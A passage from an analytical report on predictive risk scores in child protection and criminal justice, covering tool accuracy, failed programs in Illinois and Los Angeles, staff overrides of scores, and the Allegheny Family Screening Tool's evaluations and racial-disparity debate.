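| Low | 16.9% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 31.3% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| High | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Very high | 49.4% | 22.9% | 13.4% |

Families with higher risk grades had worse outcomes on all three measures. But about one in 19 families graded low risk had confirmed abuse or neglect within 18 months, and none of the measures counts serious injuries or deaths.

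### Which tools predict better

*Relative Validity of Actuarial- and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems* (Baird and Wagner, 2000) found that the actuarial scale separated high-risk from low-risk families better than the consensus-based tools did. Baird and Wagner worked for the organization that developed SDM, so the result needed support from other researchers.

*Predicting child maltreatment* (Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge, 2017) pooled 30 studies of 27 tools, covering 87,329 people. It found an average AUC of 0.681, with actuarial tools ahead of those that rely on clinical judgment. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (Zhu, Pan and Zhao, 2025) pooled 28 studies covering 136,700 people and found almost the same overall AUC, 0.686, but a different order. Structured professional judgment had the highest average, at 0.751, followed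 by actuarial tools at 0.662 and consensus tools at 0.580. The difference between actuarial and consensus tools was not statistically significant.

The 2025 result is weak evidence for structured judgment over scoring because researchers mostly tested the seven structured judgment tools and 16 actuarial ones in different studies, on different families and against different outcomes. Chevalier's review of violence risk could compare the two methods on the same people. One child health tool, a questionnaire called IPARAN that Dutch parents fill in when a health worker visits, has been tested this way. *Screening tools used by paediatric healthcare providers to identify child maltreatment* (2025) reports that IPARAN identified two thirds of the cases but was not significantly better than the nurses' own judgment, and that the two together had the highest AUC.

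An AUC of 0.68 also doesn't help a busy agency much. If the scores follow the two bell curves used earlier and a team can respond to only the highest-scoring tenth of reports, it will reach about 27% of the children who come to harm.

### A "100 percent" risk in Illinois

Rapid Safety Feedback began in Hillsborough County, Florida, after nine child deaths between 2009 and 2012. Eckerd, a private provider of child welfare services, searched past cases for risk factors and launched the program in 2013. The Chronicle of Social Change, a news site about child welfare, reported in 2015 that no child had died there since, but noted that the county had also added many more investigators. Deaths would probably have fallen anyway, because the county acted after an unusually high number of them.

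Illinois then bought the program for $366,000. According to the Chicago Tribune, the program gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100, meant to rank their risk of death or serious injury within two years. Gizmodo's summary of the newspaper's findings says the program gave 4,100 children a 90% probability and 369 a 100% probability. It had not flagged Itachi Boyle or Semaj Crosby, two children under the age of two who died after several allegations. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the program, which she said "didn't seem to be predicting much".

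The scores could not have been real probabilities. If 4,100 children each had a 90% chance, about 3,700 would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses* reports 1,750 deaths from abuse or neglect in the United States in 2016. Illinois has about 4% of the population, which suggests about 140 deaths in two years. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but probably not common enough to bring the total to 3,700.

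Eckerd Connects, as the company is now called, defended its model and blamed errors in the data that Illinois had supplied. It said the program applied the patterns of past deaths and severe maltreatment to current cases. By that description, a score of 99 means that a case closely resembles the worst past cases, not that the child has a 99% chance of dying. Such a ranking can still help a team decide which files to read first, but the team cannot compare a score with a probability threshold such as 0.5% or 20%.

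The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018) found that the vendor had later called its own wording "confusing". The report also describes private agencies that had to accept families with a 99% rating without extra money from the department. The inspector general thought such ratings should have made staff consider going to court or adding services, which would have been right if the numbers had meant what they appeared to mean. If they didn't, the department should have stopped showing them to staff.

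The program failed to flag two children who died, but calculating its miss rate would require the score of every child who died or was badly hurt.

### 171 children found in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County has figures for both kinds of error because it tested its program, AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), on past records and never used it on live cases. The software company SAS built AURA. It identified the deaths, near-deaths and other critical incidents of 2011 and 2012 and traced the reports made about those children in the six months before each incident. SAS used these reports, along with police, mental health, and drug and alcohol records, to build a score that ran up to 1,000.

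SAS then scored the reports from 2013. The Chronicle of Social Change reports that about 4,000 of them, or 11 a day, scored 900 or more, though LAist gives the cut-off as 800. In 171 of these reports, the child died, nearly died or was severely injured within six months. SAS put this at 76% of all such cases, so AURA must have missed about 54.

The county dropped AURA because, according to Nash, its 3,829 false alarms could have overwhelmed the department and SAS kept the formula secret. NCCPR, an advocacy group critical of these tools, emphasizes the false alarm rate of over 95% in *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017).

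That percentage is a poor reason to reject a tool. There were only about 225 severe cases, so even a tool that caught every one would have been wrong about 94% of the reports if it flagged 4,000. A more useful figure is that AURA raised 22 false alarms for each severe case it found. If a flag had meant only that a supervisor reread the file, 11 flags a day would have added little work for a department that received 220,000 reports a year.

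A better reason for caution is that the result looks too good. AURA caught 76% of the severe cases by flagging less than 2% of reports, which implies an AUC of about 0.98 under the bell-curve assumption. SAS may have scored only the reports that staff investigated, which would make the flagged share larger. But using the 42,000 investigations that Los Angeles County DCFS (2024) counted in 2023, the AUC would still be about 0.93, compared with an average of 0.68 for other tools. The AUC is possibly this high because some records included information that staff added after the injury. The department planned to check SAS's results, but the published accounts describe only SAS's own test.

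### Four councils in England

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organization, spent 18 months building models with four English local authorities and published the results in September 2020. The models predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a child would be placed on a child protection plan or taken into care within a year of an assessment. All eight were decisions or actions by the authorities, not injuries or deaths. Each outcome affected between 2% and 17% of children.

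The researchers set the criterion for success in advance as an average precision (the positive predictive value averaged over all possible thresholds) above 0.65. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021) reports that none of the 24 models met this criterion and that only ten had an AUC above 0.65. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. Adding the text of social workers' reports improved some models and made others worse.

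CYP Now advises staff to ask whether such predictions are any better than guessing. The models' flags were better than guessing. Suppose an outcome affects 50 of 1,000 children. At the average error rates, a model would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss the other 40 affected children. A random choice of 25 would include one or two affected children. The model's cut-off is very cautious, with only 1.5 false alarms for each child found, and a lower one would find more. It is uncertain how many more, because most of the models ranked children poorly.

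None of the four authorities had put the models into use. Elsewhere, the London borough of Hackney had already dropped a commercial system in 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits".

### Why a child's death is so hard to predict

Nash's report lists 266 deaths among children whose cases Los Angeles investigated between 2012 and 2016, or about 53 a year. With some 220,000 reports a year, that is about one death for every 4,000 reports. If AURA had identified deaths as well as it identified severe harm, its 4,000 flags would have included about 40 deaths, and 99 out of every 100 flagged children would have survived without being flagged. Because deaths are so rare, designers usually add injuries to the outcome, but the formula then mostly fits the injuries.

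Many severely harmed children are also unknown to the agency. Of 1,211 Los Angeles children who died, nearly died or suffered a critical incident, 316 (26%) had no earlier contact with the department. No tool that scores reports could have flagged them beforehand. AURA's 76% covers only children reported in the previous six months. If 26% of severely harmed children have no earlier report, AURA would have found at most 56% of the total.

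Nash finds the SDM grades somewhat encouraging because 142 of the children who died had a high or very high grade and 112 had a low or moderate one. These counts are hard to interpret without the grades of all the other families. If half of all families get a high or very high grade, finding 56% of the deaths among them is little better than chance. In addition, 254 of the 266 deaths have a grade even though a quarter of the children in the wider group had no earlier contact, so staff seem to have graded some families only after the death. The share of deaths with a low or moderate grade beforehand could therefore differ from the recorded 44%.

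The third difficulty is that the records describe a family's dealings with the agency as much as the danger to the child. Saxena and colleagues compared WARM forms from Washington State with caseworkers' notes on the same cases. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk on that item 31.5% of the time. The researchers warn that a mismatch isn't always a mistake, since a worker may record that abuse happened and also note that a parent now protects the child.

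Of the WARM items, the parent's cooperation with the agency was the strongest predictor of the overall risk rating. A frightened mother who won't open the door may therefore get a higher rating than a father who politely lets the worker in, even though a parent who is hiding injuries has good reason to cooperate. A formula built on such ratings would reproduce the mistake.

### Predicting removal instead of harm

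Most designers therefore choose a more common event to predict. Los Angeles now sorts new investigations by the probability of "future system involvement", and the score used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts removal from home. Researchers do the same when they test tools. *Early detection of risk for maltreatment within Dutch preventive child health care* (Van der Put, Stolwijk and Staal, 2023) used child protection activity as a stand-in for maltreatment.

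A model that predicts removal from the home is predicting what social workers and courts will do. If they have removed children more readily from poor families than from richer ones in the same danger, the model will give poor children higher scores. A child killed at home before anyone intervened was never removed, so the training data records the same outcome for that child as for one who grew up safely, and a low score counts as correct for both. Once staff can see the score, a high one may make them more willing to remove the child, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

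Defenders of using removal as an outcome measure argue that it is among the firmer signs of danger in the records. Anyone can make a report by phone, whereas keeping a child out of the home for long usually requires a court to accept evidence of danger. The Californian figures partly support this argument. The rate of new investigations roughly triples from the lowest SDM grade to the highest, while the rate of removal rises ninefold. Part of the rise in removals may have occurred because staff knew the grade when they decided whether to remove a child.

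Confirmed abuse is a weaker proxy, yet Los Angeles staff relied on it. Among severely harmed children graded high or very high risk, the department opened a case for 304 of the 471 whose allegations it had confirmed, but for only 5 of the 167 whose allegations it had not. SDM had graded the family of Yonatan, an 11-year-old who died in August 2016, high risk in four investigations. Each time, the department had found the allegation unfounded or inconclusive. His mother was accused of causing his death. The high grades had no effect because the department relied on proof of past abuse.

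Removal is a reasonable outcome to predict when the response is a visit or an offer of help, because most children whom courts remove needed attention. But predicting removal does not show that a score can find the children who will die. Researchers would have to test that by comparing scores with deaths and injuries recorded by hospitals and coroners. Estimating a miss rate for deaths to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 deaths. Los Angeles has that many in two years, but a county with a tenth as many deaths would take twenty years to reach that number.

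## Case records of staff overriding a score

Most agencies that use a score let staff override it. *Betting Against the Odds* traces this power to the long debate over whether to rely on formulas or judgment. American courts have also wanted people to be able to depart from a score. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges kept discretion over how to use them.

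### Who may change a grade

California's Structured Decision Making (SDM) forms also have a South Australian version. The South Australia Department for Child Protection's *Initial Risk Assessment for Abuse and Neglect Policy and Procedures Manual* (2021) describes two kinds of override. A mandatory override sets the grade to high, whatever the score, if any of four conditions applies, such as a non-accidental injury to a child under three. A worker who thinks the grade is too low may use a discretionary override to raise it by one level, but she must write down the reason and get her supervisor's approval. She may not lower the grade.

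The discretionary override has less effect than it seems to. The department normally closes low-risk and moderate-risk cases unless a safety issue remains, and keeps high-risk cases open with three face-to-face contacts a month. If a worker raises a family from low to moderate, the recommendation is still to close the case. To keep it open, she has to depart from that recommendation and record why. Managers can also close a high-risk case if the score came only from the family's history and the parents have none of the listed problems now. So staff can give a high-risk family a weaker response, although nobody may lower its grade. In California, a worker who reassesses an open case may lower the grade by one step, because by then she has usually known the family for at least six months.

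Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which turns 15 factors into a score from 0 to 18 and then into one of four risk levels. Officers may raise or lower the level. Policy overrides cover people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. To override for any other reason, the officer must write a full justification. A supervisor reviews every request.

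UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research by Bosk and Feely on two American states with the same kind of child welfare risk assessment. In one, where the legislature had mandated the assessment, staff applied it strictly, using it in place of clinical judgment. In the other, staff always filled it in but applied it very differently.

### What happened to the people whose grades changed

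*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) collected 21 studies of eight tools for adult and young offenders. Where researchers had analyzed the overridden people separately, the original grades were only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.674 (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711). Staff overrides lowered the AUC to 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646).

The fall in predictive accuracy is smaller when researchers include everyone the tool graded, because staff leave most grades unchanged. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, studied young people in Ohio, where staff had overridden 7% of grades. The original grades predicted reoffending better than the adjusted ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

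The largest set of records comes from the federal system. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people for two years after their first PCRA assessment. Officers had overridden 27,480 grades (10.6%), and about 99% of these changes raised the grade. Among people whose grades were overridden, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

To see whether officers had spotted real danger, we need to compare people whose risk level they raised with people at the same original level whose level they left unchanged. The researchers matched overridden people with others of similar score, age, sex and race in the same court district. The last column below is approximate because it is derived from their published odds ratios.

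| Level given by the score | Overridden people with a new arrest | Matched people without an override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | about 6% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | about 18% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | about 29% |

The two groups had almost the same arrest rates. An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, which Cohen and colleagues also describe, found the same thing. The officers' choices were hardly better than random selection at predicting new arrests among people scored at the same risk level.

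The people whom officers moved to a higher risk level may really have been more dangerous, with closer supervision keeping them out of trouble. This is possible but unlikely, because the supervision would have had to cancel out the extra danger almost exactly at all three levels. Cohen and colleagues instead reject this explanation because 15.0% of the overridden people had a new arrest whether they were counted by their original or their adjusted levels. That is not evidence against it, since both counts cover the same people and must give the same total.

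### What a lower AUC says about misses

Suppose staff decide to change the grades of 200 people. The score graded 100 of them low, of whom 5 will do serious harm, and 100 moderate, of whom 15 will. The agency responds only to high grades, so it would miss all 20 under the original grades, which have an AUC of 0.64. If staff raise everyone to high, the AUC drops to 0.5 because everyone has the same grade. The agency then misses none of the 20 but has 180 false alarms.

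Something similar happened in federal supervision. Before the overrides, only 33 of the 27,480 people were at the top level, and about 6 of them had a new arrest. Afterwards 17,001 were at the top level, and about 2,870 of them had a new arrest, which was 70% of all the arrests in the group. The AUC was lower after the overrides, but there were far fewer misses, if a miss means an arrest of someone below the top level. For each additional person at the top level who had a new arrest, there were about five more who had none.

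The officers could have done better than five to one by following the score. The score had placed about 57,000 people at moderate, and more than a quarter of people at that level had a new arrest. If the department had moved 17,000 of the people at moderate to the top level, it would have covered about 4,800 people who had a new arrest, instead of 2,870.

Downward overrides can add misses directly, and they are not always rare. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Guay and Parent of 3,646 people on probation or released from custody in Canada, in which staff changed 237 grades and lowered 144 of them. As in the federal study, the AUC fell among the people whose grades were changed. The fall is more worrying here for an agency trying to prevent deaths, because most of the changes meant a weaker response.

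### When a raised case takes another's place

Suppose 1,000 cases with a low grade include 10 that will end in serious harm, and staff raise the grade of 100 of them. If staff choose no better than chance, they will find one of the ten on average.

If the agency has spare capacity, an upward override doesn't take a response away from anyone else. It can't add a miss, and here it removes one, but it also adds 99 false alarms. It is therefore worth the money only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the extra response is harmless. McCafferty cites evidence that young offenders who get more intensive treatment than their risk warrants may become more criminal, in which case raising a grade could itself cause harm.

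If the team is full, the 100 raised cases displace 100 others. If each of those has an 8% risk, eight cases that will end in harm lose their urgent response, and staff must find more than eight of the ten hidden cases for a net gain. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, finding eight would take an AUC of about 0.94 among cases that the score has already graded alike. Staff with an AUC of 0.70, about what the best-tested violence tools achieve, would find three, for a net loss of five.

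An upward-only rule should be judged by whether the raised cases end in harm more often than the cases they displace. Federal officers' overrides would have failed this test if the officers' hours were fixed. Among the people they raised to the top level, 17% were arrested again, against roughly 40% of the matched people whose own scores put them there. Giving 100 places to the raised group instead of the matched group would cover about 23 fewer people who went on to be arrested again.

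An agency can run this test only if it knows which cases it displaced, and that is hard to find out under a rule that only lets staff raise grades. Nobody has to choose which cases get less attention, so visits get shorter or later for everyone else and no form records the change. If staff could also lower grades, someone would have to name the case that can wait and give a reason.

The few downward overrides in the federal data suggest that officers can lower risk levels with some skill. Of the 175 people they moved down to the low level, 9.7% had a new arrest, about half the rate for people whom the score put one level higher. Either the officers knew something good about them or lighter supervision meant that fewer offences came to light. The rate was still higher than the 6% for other people at the low level, and it represents only 17 arrests, so it would be a mistake to build a policy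 on it. But a rule allowing only upward overrides would have prevented these changes, the only kind that seems to have been based on real information.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

Bail decisions offer a cleaner version of the fixed-capacity test. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, releasing 54% of the defendants the algorithm would have detained and detaining 12% of those it would have released.

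Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, because a judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends will see less crime among those she releases even if she is no better at choosing whom to release. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed a court date or had a new arrest before the case ended. A judge whose released defendants had fewer of these failures chose better than the algorithm while using the same number of jail places.

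Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers estimated it using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random within a shift. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others fewer. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The estimate depends on the line being accurate at that end, but the results were similar when they drew it in other ways.

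On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by making their overrides at random. The results were similar for new violent crime alone, although that category is still much broader than killing.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and the defendants involved looked much the same on the algorithm's own factors. The two groups differed in how they used facts the algorithm left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of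 AI in judicial decisions, describes a further check in which a model given the additional facts in the case reports predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions less accurately.

This is the best evidence that some overrides contain real information, but it is hard for an agency to use. The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones. The better judges had similar experience and politics to the rest, so choosing overriders by seniority would probably not help. The only notable difference was that the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Teaching all overriders which facts the good judges use might help, though Angelova and colleagues did not test that.

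### Why staff mostly raise grades

The judges changed recommendations in both directions, but the pretrial services officers who advised them suggested an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always for detention. In federal supervision, officers lowered only 33 of about 22,000 top-level grades.

Fear of blame is an obvious explanation, because the form that lowers a grade carries the officer's signature. Direct evidence for this is scarce, but Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions, only some of which came with an algorithm's recommendation. When the algorithm recommended leniency, lenient decisions in marginal cases rose by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to it afterwards. If so, officers lose all of this protection when they lower a high grade but none of it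 when they raise a low one.

A shocking recent case can have the same effect. After the weaker bail judges heard a case in which a released defendant had a new arrest for serious violence, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, but their results did not measurably improve.

Officers also count the same facts twice. Drug or alcohol abuse was the most common reason for a discretionary override in the federal records, appearing in 25% of them, but the PCRA already scores it, along with criminal history, employment and the company a person keeps. Over half of the reasons repeated factors already in the tool. The developers chose the points using past cases, and the arrest rates in the table above give little sign that officers improved on them, though an officer may be right in a given case that the tool gives too little weight to a severe addiction. Other reasons concerned workload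 rather than danger. Some officers moved people to a higher level because those people had to wear a location monitor, which takes more of an officer's time.

The nature of the offence matters most. Officers moved 93% of people with a sex offender policy override to the top federal risk level, and the AUC in this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51, almost the same as chance. Cohen and colleagues describe officers who think such people are untreatable and that the system should "err on the side of caution". In this group, 13.6% had a new arrest for any offence, compared with 18.9% of everyone under supervision.

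Some of this caution is defensible, because a new sexual assault is much worse than the average new arrest. That justifies setting a lower threshold for these people while still ranking them by score. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, tested how well a Canadian tool predicted sexual reoffending, which occurred in 3.73% of the sex offenders. The score had an AUC of 0.74 for this outcome, so men with higher scores were generally more likely to reoffend sexually. Staff overrode 35% of the grades of people convicted of sex offences and 15% of everyone else's. Accuracy fell after these overrides on every measure of reoffending, most of all for the sex offenders. Wormith and colleagues also found that staff had relied on characteristics unrelated to risk.

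Cohen and colleagues advise agencies against banning overrides, because officers who can't change a grade may ignore it or adjust the item scores until they get the total they want. Adjusting the item scores would be worse than an override, since the records would no longer show the original score. They recommend that officers use overrides sparingly, and cite tool developers' suggestions of at most 10% of assessments, or perhaps 2 to 3%. A cap limits the damage from bad overrides but doesn't help officers choose which scores to override. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) identifies better grounds for an override, namely errors in the data and unusual facts about the case that make the algorithm unreliable. Most of the written reasons in the federal records would not meet this standard, though a remark like Daniel's about finishing things with his brother would.

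### Why judgment seems to help in one method and hurt in the other

These results seem to conflict with those for structured professional judgment (SPJ), even though in both methods a professional looks at a list of factors and departs from their sum. Chevalier found that the SPJ assessor's final grade predicts as well as the total score and adds information to it.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Chevalier tested what the grade adds to the score, while most override studies test whether the new grade predicts better than the old one. A change can contain useful information and still predict worse than the original grade, for instance by moving people up too far. The fair comparison is therefore between people with the same score whom staff did and did not raise. If federal officers had matched the doubled odds in Chevalier's data, about 11% of the people they raised from low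 and about 30% of those they raised from low/moderate would have had a new arrest. The actual figures were 7.0% and 18.7%, and discretionary overrides alone reached only 7.4% and 20.6%. The different tests therefore don't explain the whole gap, at least between these two sets of records.

Many SPJ ratings come from researchers, who will never have to explain a death, while a probation officer knows the person, is short of time and may have to answer for the result. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, a study of an SPJ tool in Dutch secure youth care, gives similar reasons for expecting lower accuracy than in research studies, including time pressure and differences in training. If these differences are the main reason SPJ ratings have done better than overrides, ratings by ordinary staff will drift upward as overrides do, and much of the advantage will disappear.

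Judgment also enters the methods at different points. An HCR-20 assessor doesn't start from a total, so she can weigh each factor once. A probation officer starts from a grade that already includes the addiction and has to judge only what the grade leaves out. This is harder, and the written reasons show that officers often go back to judging the whole case. An assessor also has more room to improve on the HCR-20's total, which counts every factor equally, than on a total whose points come from data.

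Staff made about half of the federal overrides by applying a policy to a category of people, not by judging the individual case. Most of the fall in accuracy came from the sex offender policy. Among discretionary overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63, which is much closer to the SPJ result of no change.

An agency could find out how much of the problem comes from double counting by asking staff to record their own grade before they see the score. It would then have two separate estimates for each case, as Chevalier did. After a few years, it could check whether people whom staff had graded as higher risk than their score indicated came to harm, or caused it, more often than others with the same score.

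## A child abuse hotline before and after a score was introduced

In August 2016, staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began to see a risk score for each family. A computer model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score, and the staff decide whether to investigate. Several research teams have compared staff decisions before and after the score was introduced. One team used a fault in the first version of the tool to examine what staff did when the score was wrong.

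Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges physical or sexual abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, about four in five reports, which describe a more general risk such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool can therefore contribute to a missed case only when the caller has not alleged abuse. Before 2016, staff made this decision by reviewing the family's records and using their own judgment. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) later scored those older reports with a newer version of the tool. Staff had investigated 31% of the children in the lowest-risk group and only 51% of those in the highest.

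### From 800 facts to one number

The designers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, built the model from nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and 800 facts from the county's records. The records cover earlier child welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health care for everyone named in a report. The model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the child again, but the county dropped that outcome because a new report does not necessarily mean serious abuse.

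The tool converts the estimate into a rank from 1 to 20, so a score of 20 corresponds to the top 5% of past cases. Each report is given the highest score of any child on it. That is probably one reason about a quarter of children now fall under the rule for scores of 18 to 20, even though those scores cover only 15% of the ranks.

A similar model in California predicted foster care placement better than the Structured Decision Making form that caseworkers there fill in. Of the 7% of children the model rated at highest risk, 75% later entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group picked by the form. Two designers of the Allegheny score worked on that comparison, so it needs an independent check.

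### Who may overrule the score

In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more put a "mandatory screen-in" label on the report. Despite the name, staff could still screen it out if a supervisor approved. The county replaced this version in November 2018 and reset the model's weights in July 2019. Since October 2019 it has used these rules:

| Score | Children on the report | What the screener sees | Default |
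|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one aged 16 or under | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Screen out |
| All other reports | | The number | None |

Supervisors can override either default, and often do. The investigators who visit the family never see the score, so it can't directly influence whether they open a case or ask a judge to remove the child.

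The county requires a supervisor's approval both to investigate a family labeled low-risk and to close a report labeled high-risk. *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a post on the blog Child Welfare Monitor, gives different score limits and describes screeners overriding the low-risk label on their own. Letting them do so would be better if missing a case is much worse than making an unneeded visit and the county has investigators to spare.

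At the end of October 2026, the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use and the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm" within two years, although the model predicts removal.

### When the hotline displayed the wrong score

For part of the tool's first 17 months, some scores were wrong because faulty database queries returned zero for some facts about a family, as if it had no history of that kind. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with scores recalculated afterwards. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low.

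The researchers left out reports without a score, reports that the law required staff to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. The tool changed which families staff chose to investigate, but they still investigated about 45% of the reports, probably because they were already investigating as many as they could.

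| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Corrected score in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
| Corrected score in the mandatory range, after the tool | 71% |
| Displayed a mandatory label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Displayed a mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

Staff followed the mandatory label less often when it was wrong, even though they still needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. But they investigated 57% of the wrongly labeled families, about the same rate as for the truly highest-scoring families before the tool, so the wrong label may still have led to unnecessary visits to some families.

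Staff did better with scores that were too low, the error that leads to missed cases. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened or continued a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others.

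This is good evidence that a wrong score did not stop staff from using what they could find out for themselves, but weaker evidence that they can spot a wrong score. The zeros hid part of a family's history from the model, though staff could still read it in the same records. They may have ignored the score in these cases, or never noticed anything odd about it. The study also uses the corrected score as its standard, so it doesn't show whether staff recognize a child in danger whom the tool ranks low even when it is working properly.

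All of these staff had learned the job before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this helped them, and leave open whether people hired later would do as well. Ten years after the launch, many staff have probably never worked without the tool, so the result may not describe the hotline today.

### How screeners use and correct the score

Hotline screeners are better placed than federal probation officers to correct a score, because the score condenses old records and the screener has just heard the caller describe what happened this week. Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed the county's screeners in 2022. They found that the screeners used the details of the allegation to explain the family's situation, then used that explanation to decide whether to rely on the score.

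The screeners did not know which facts the tool used or how much each one counted. Some ran the tool again with slightly different data to find out, and one asked a researcher. A screener who doesn't know that the score already includes a father's convictions may count them twice, as federal probation officers did with drug abuse. Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the score, or didn't want the extra work of disagreeing with it. Requiring a supervisor's approval may prevent careless closures, but it also discourages a tired screener from closing a report she has good reason to close.

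In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Wildeman analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match the score.

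Something similar seems to have happened in Allegheny County. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared families reported before the tool with those reported under the 2019 rules, adjusting for differences between the two groups. The likelihood of an investigation rose by 21 percentage points for children with a high-risk label and fell by 7 points for those with a low-risk label. For children just below the high-risk label, it fell by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. So most of the tool's effect came from the labels and their defaults rather than from the score itself.

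### The first evaluation

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool with about 34,000 reported in the 18 months after its full launch. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

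Decisions to investigate became more accurate, though some of the gain faded. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate. Only some analyses found this fall statistically significant, but accuracy fell for all 11 screeners who had enough cases to compare. The largest fall was among children aged 4 to 6. When the tool arrived, the county had also stopped requiring a home visit before staff could close a report on these children, and now required one only for children under 4. This change may explain the fall better than the score does. If so, it is a warning against dropping an old safeguard when buying a new tool.

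The tool also did not make the 11 screeners' decisions noticeably more alike, although the county had adopted it partly for that purpose. With so few screeners, the evaluation could have missed a modest improvement.

### Why the county and its critics disagree about race

The American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled members, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of harms linked to AI. The county replies that the tool has reduced racial disparities. Its main evidence is *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), which compared the gaps in investigation and removal rates between Black and white children before and after the launch. To account for other changes over time, it used reports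 that the tool did not affect. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among investigated children, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

Two of these three researchers helped design the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who did not, found a similar result in the county's data. Before the tool, the county removed 8.6% of investigated Black children and 6.5% of investigated white children from their homes within six months. Under the 2019 rules, the rates were 6.7% and 6.8%. The gap closed mainly because the county removed fewer Black children.

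Their figures on investigations help explain the dispute.

| Share of reported children investigated | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, all children | 42.2% | 49.0% | 6.7 points |
| 2019 rules, all children | 43.2% | 56.6% | 13.5 points |
| Before the tool, adjusted for score and other differences | 44.1% | 49.1% | 5.0 points |
| 2019 rules, adjusted for score and other differences | 47.1% | 50.5% | 3.4 points |

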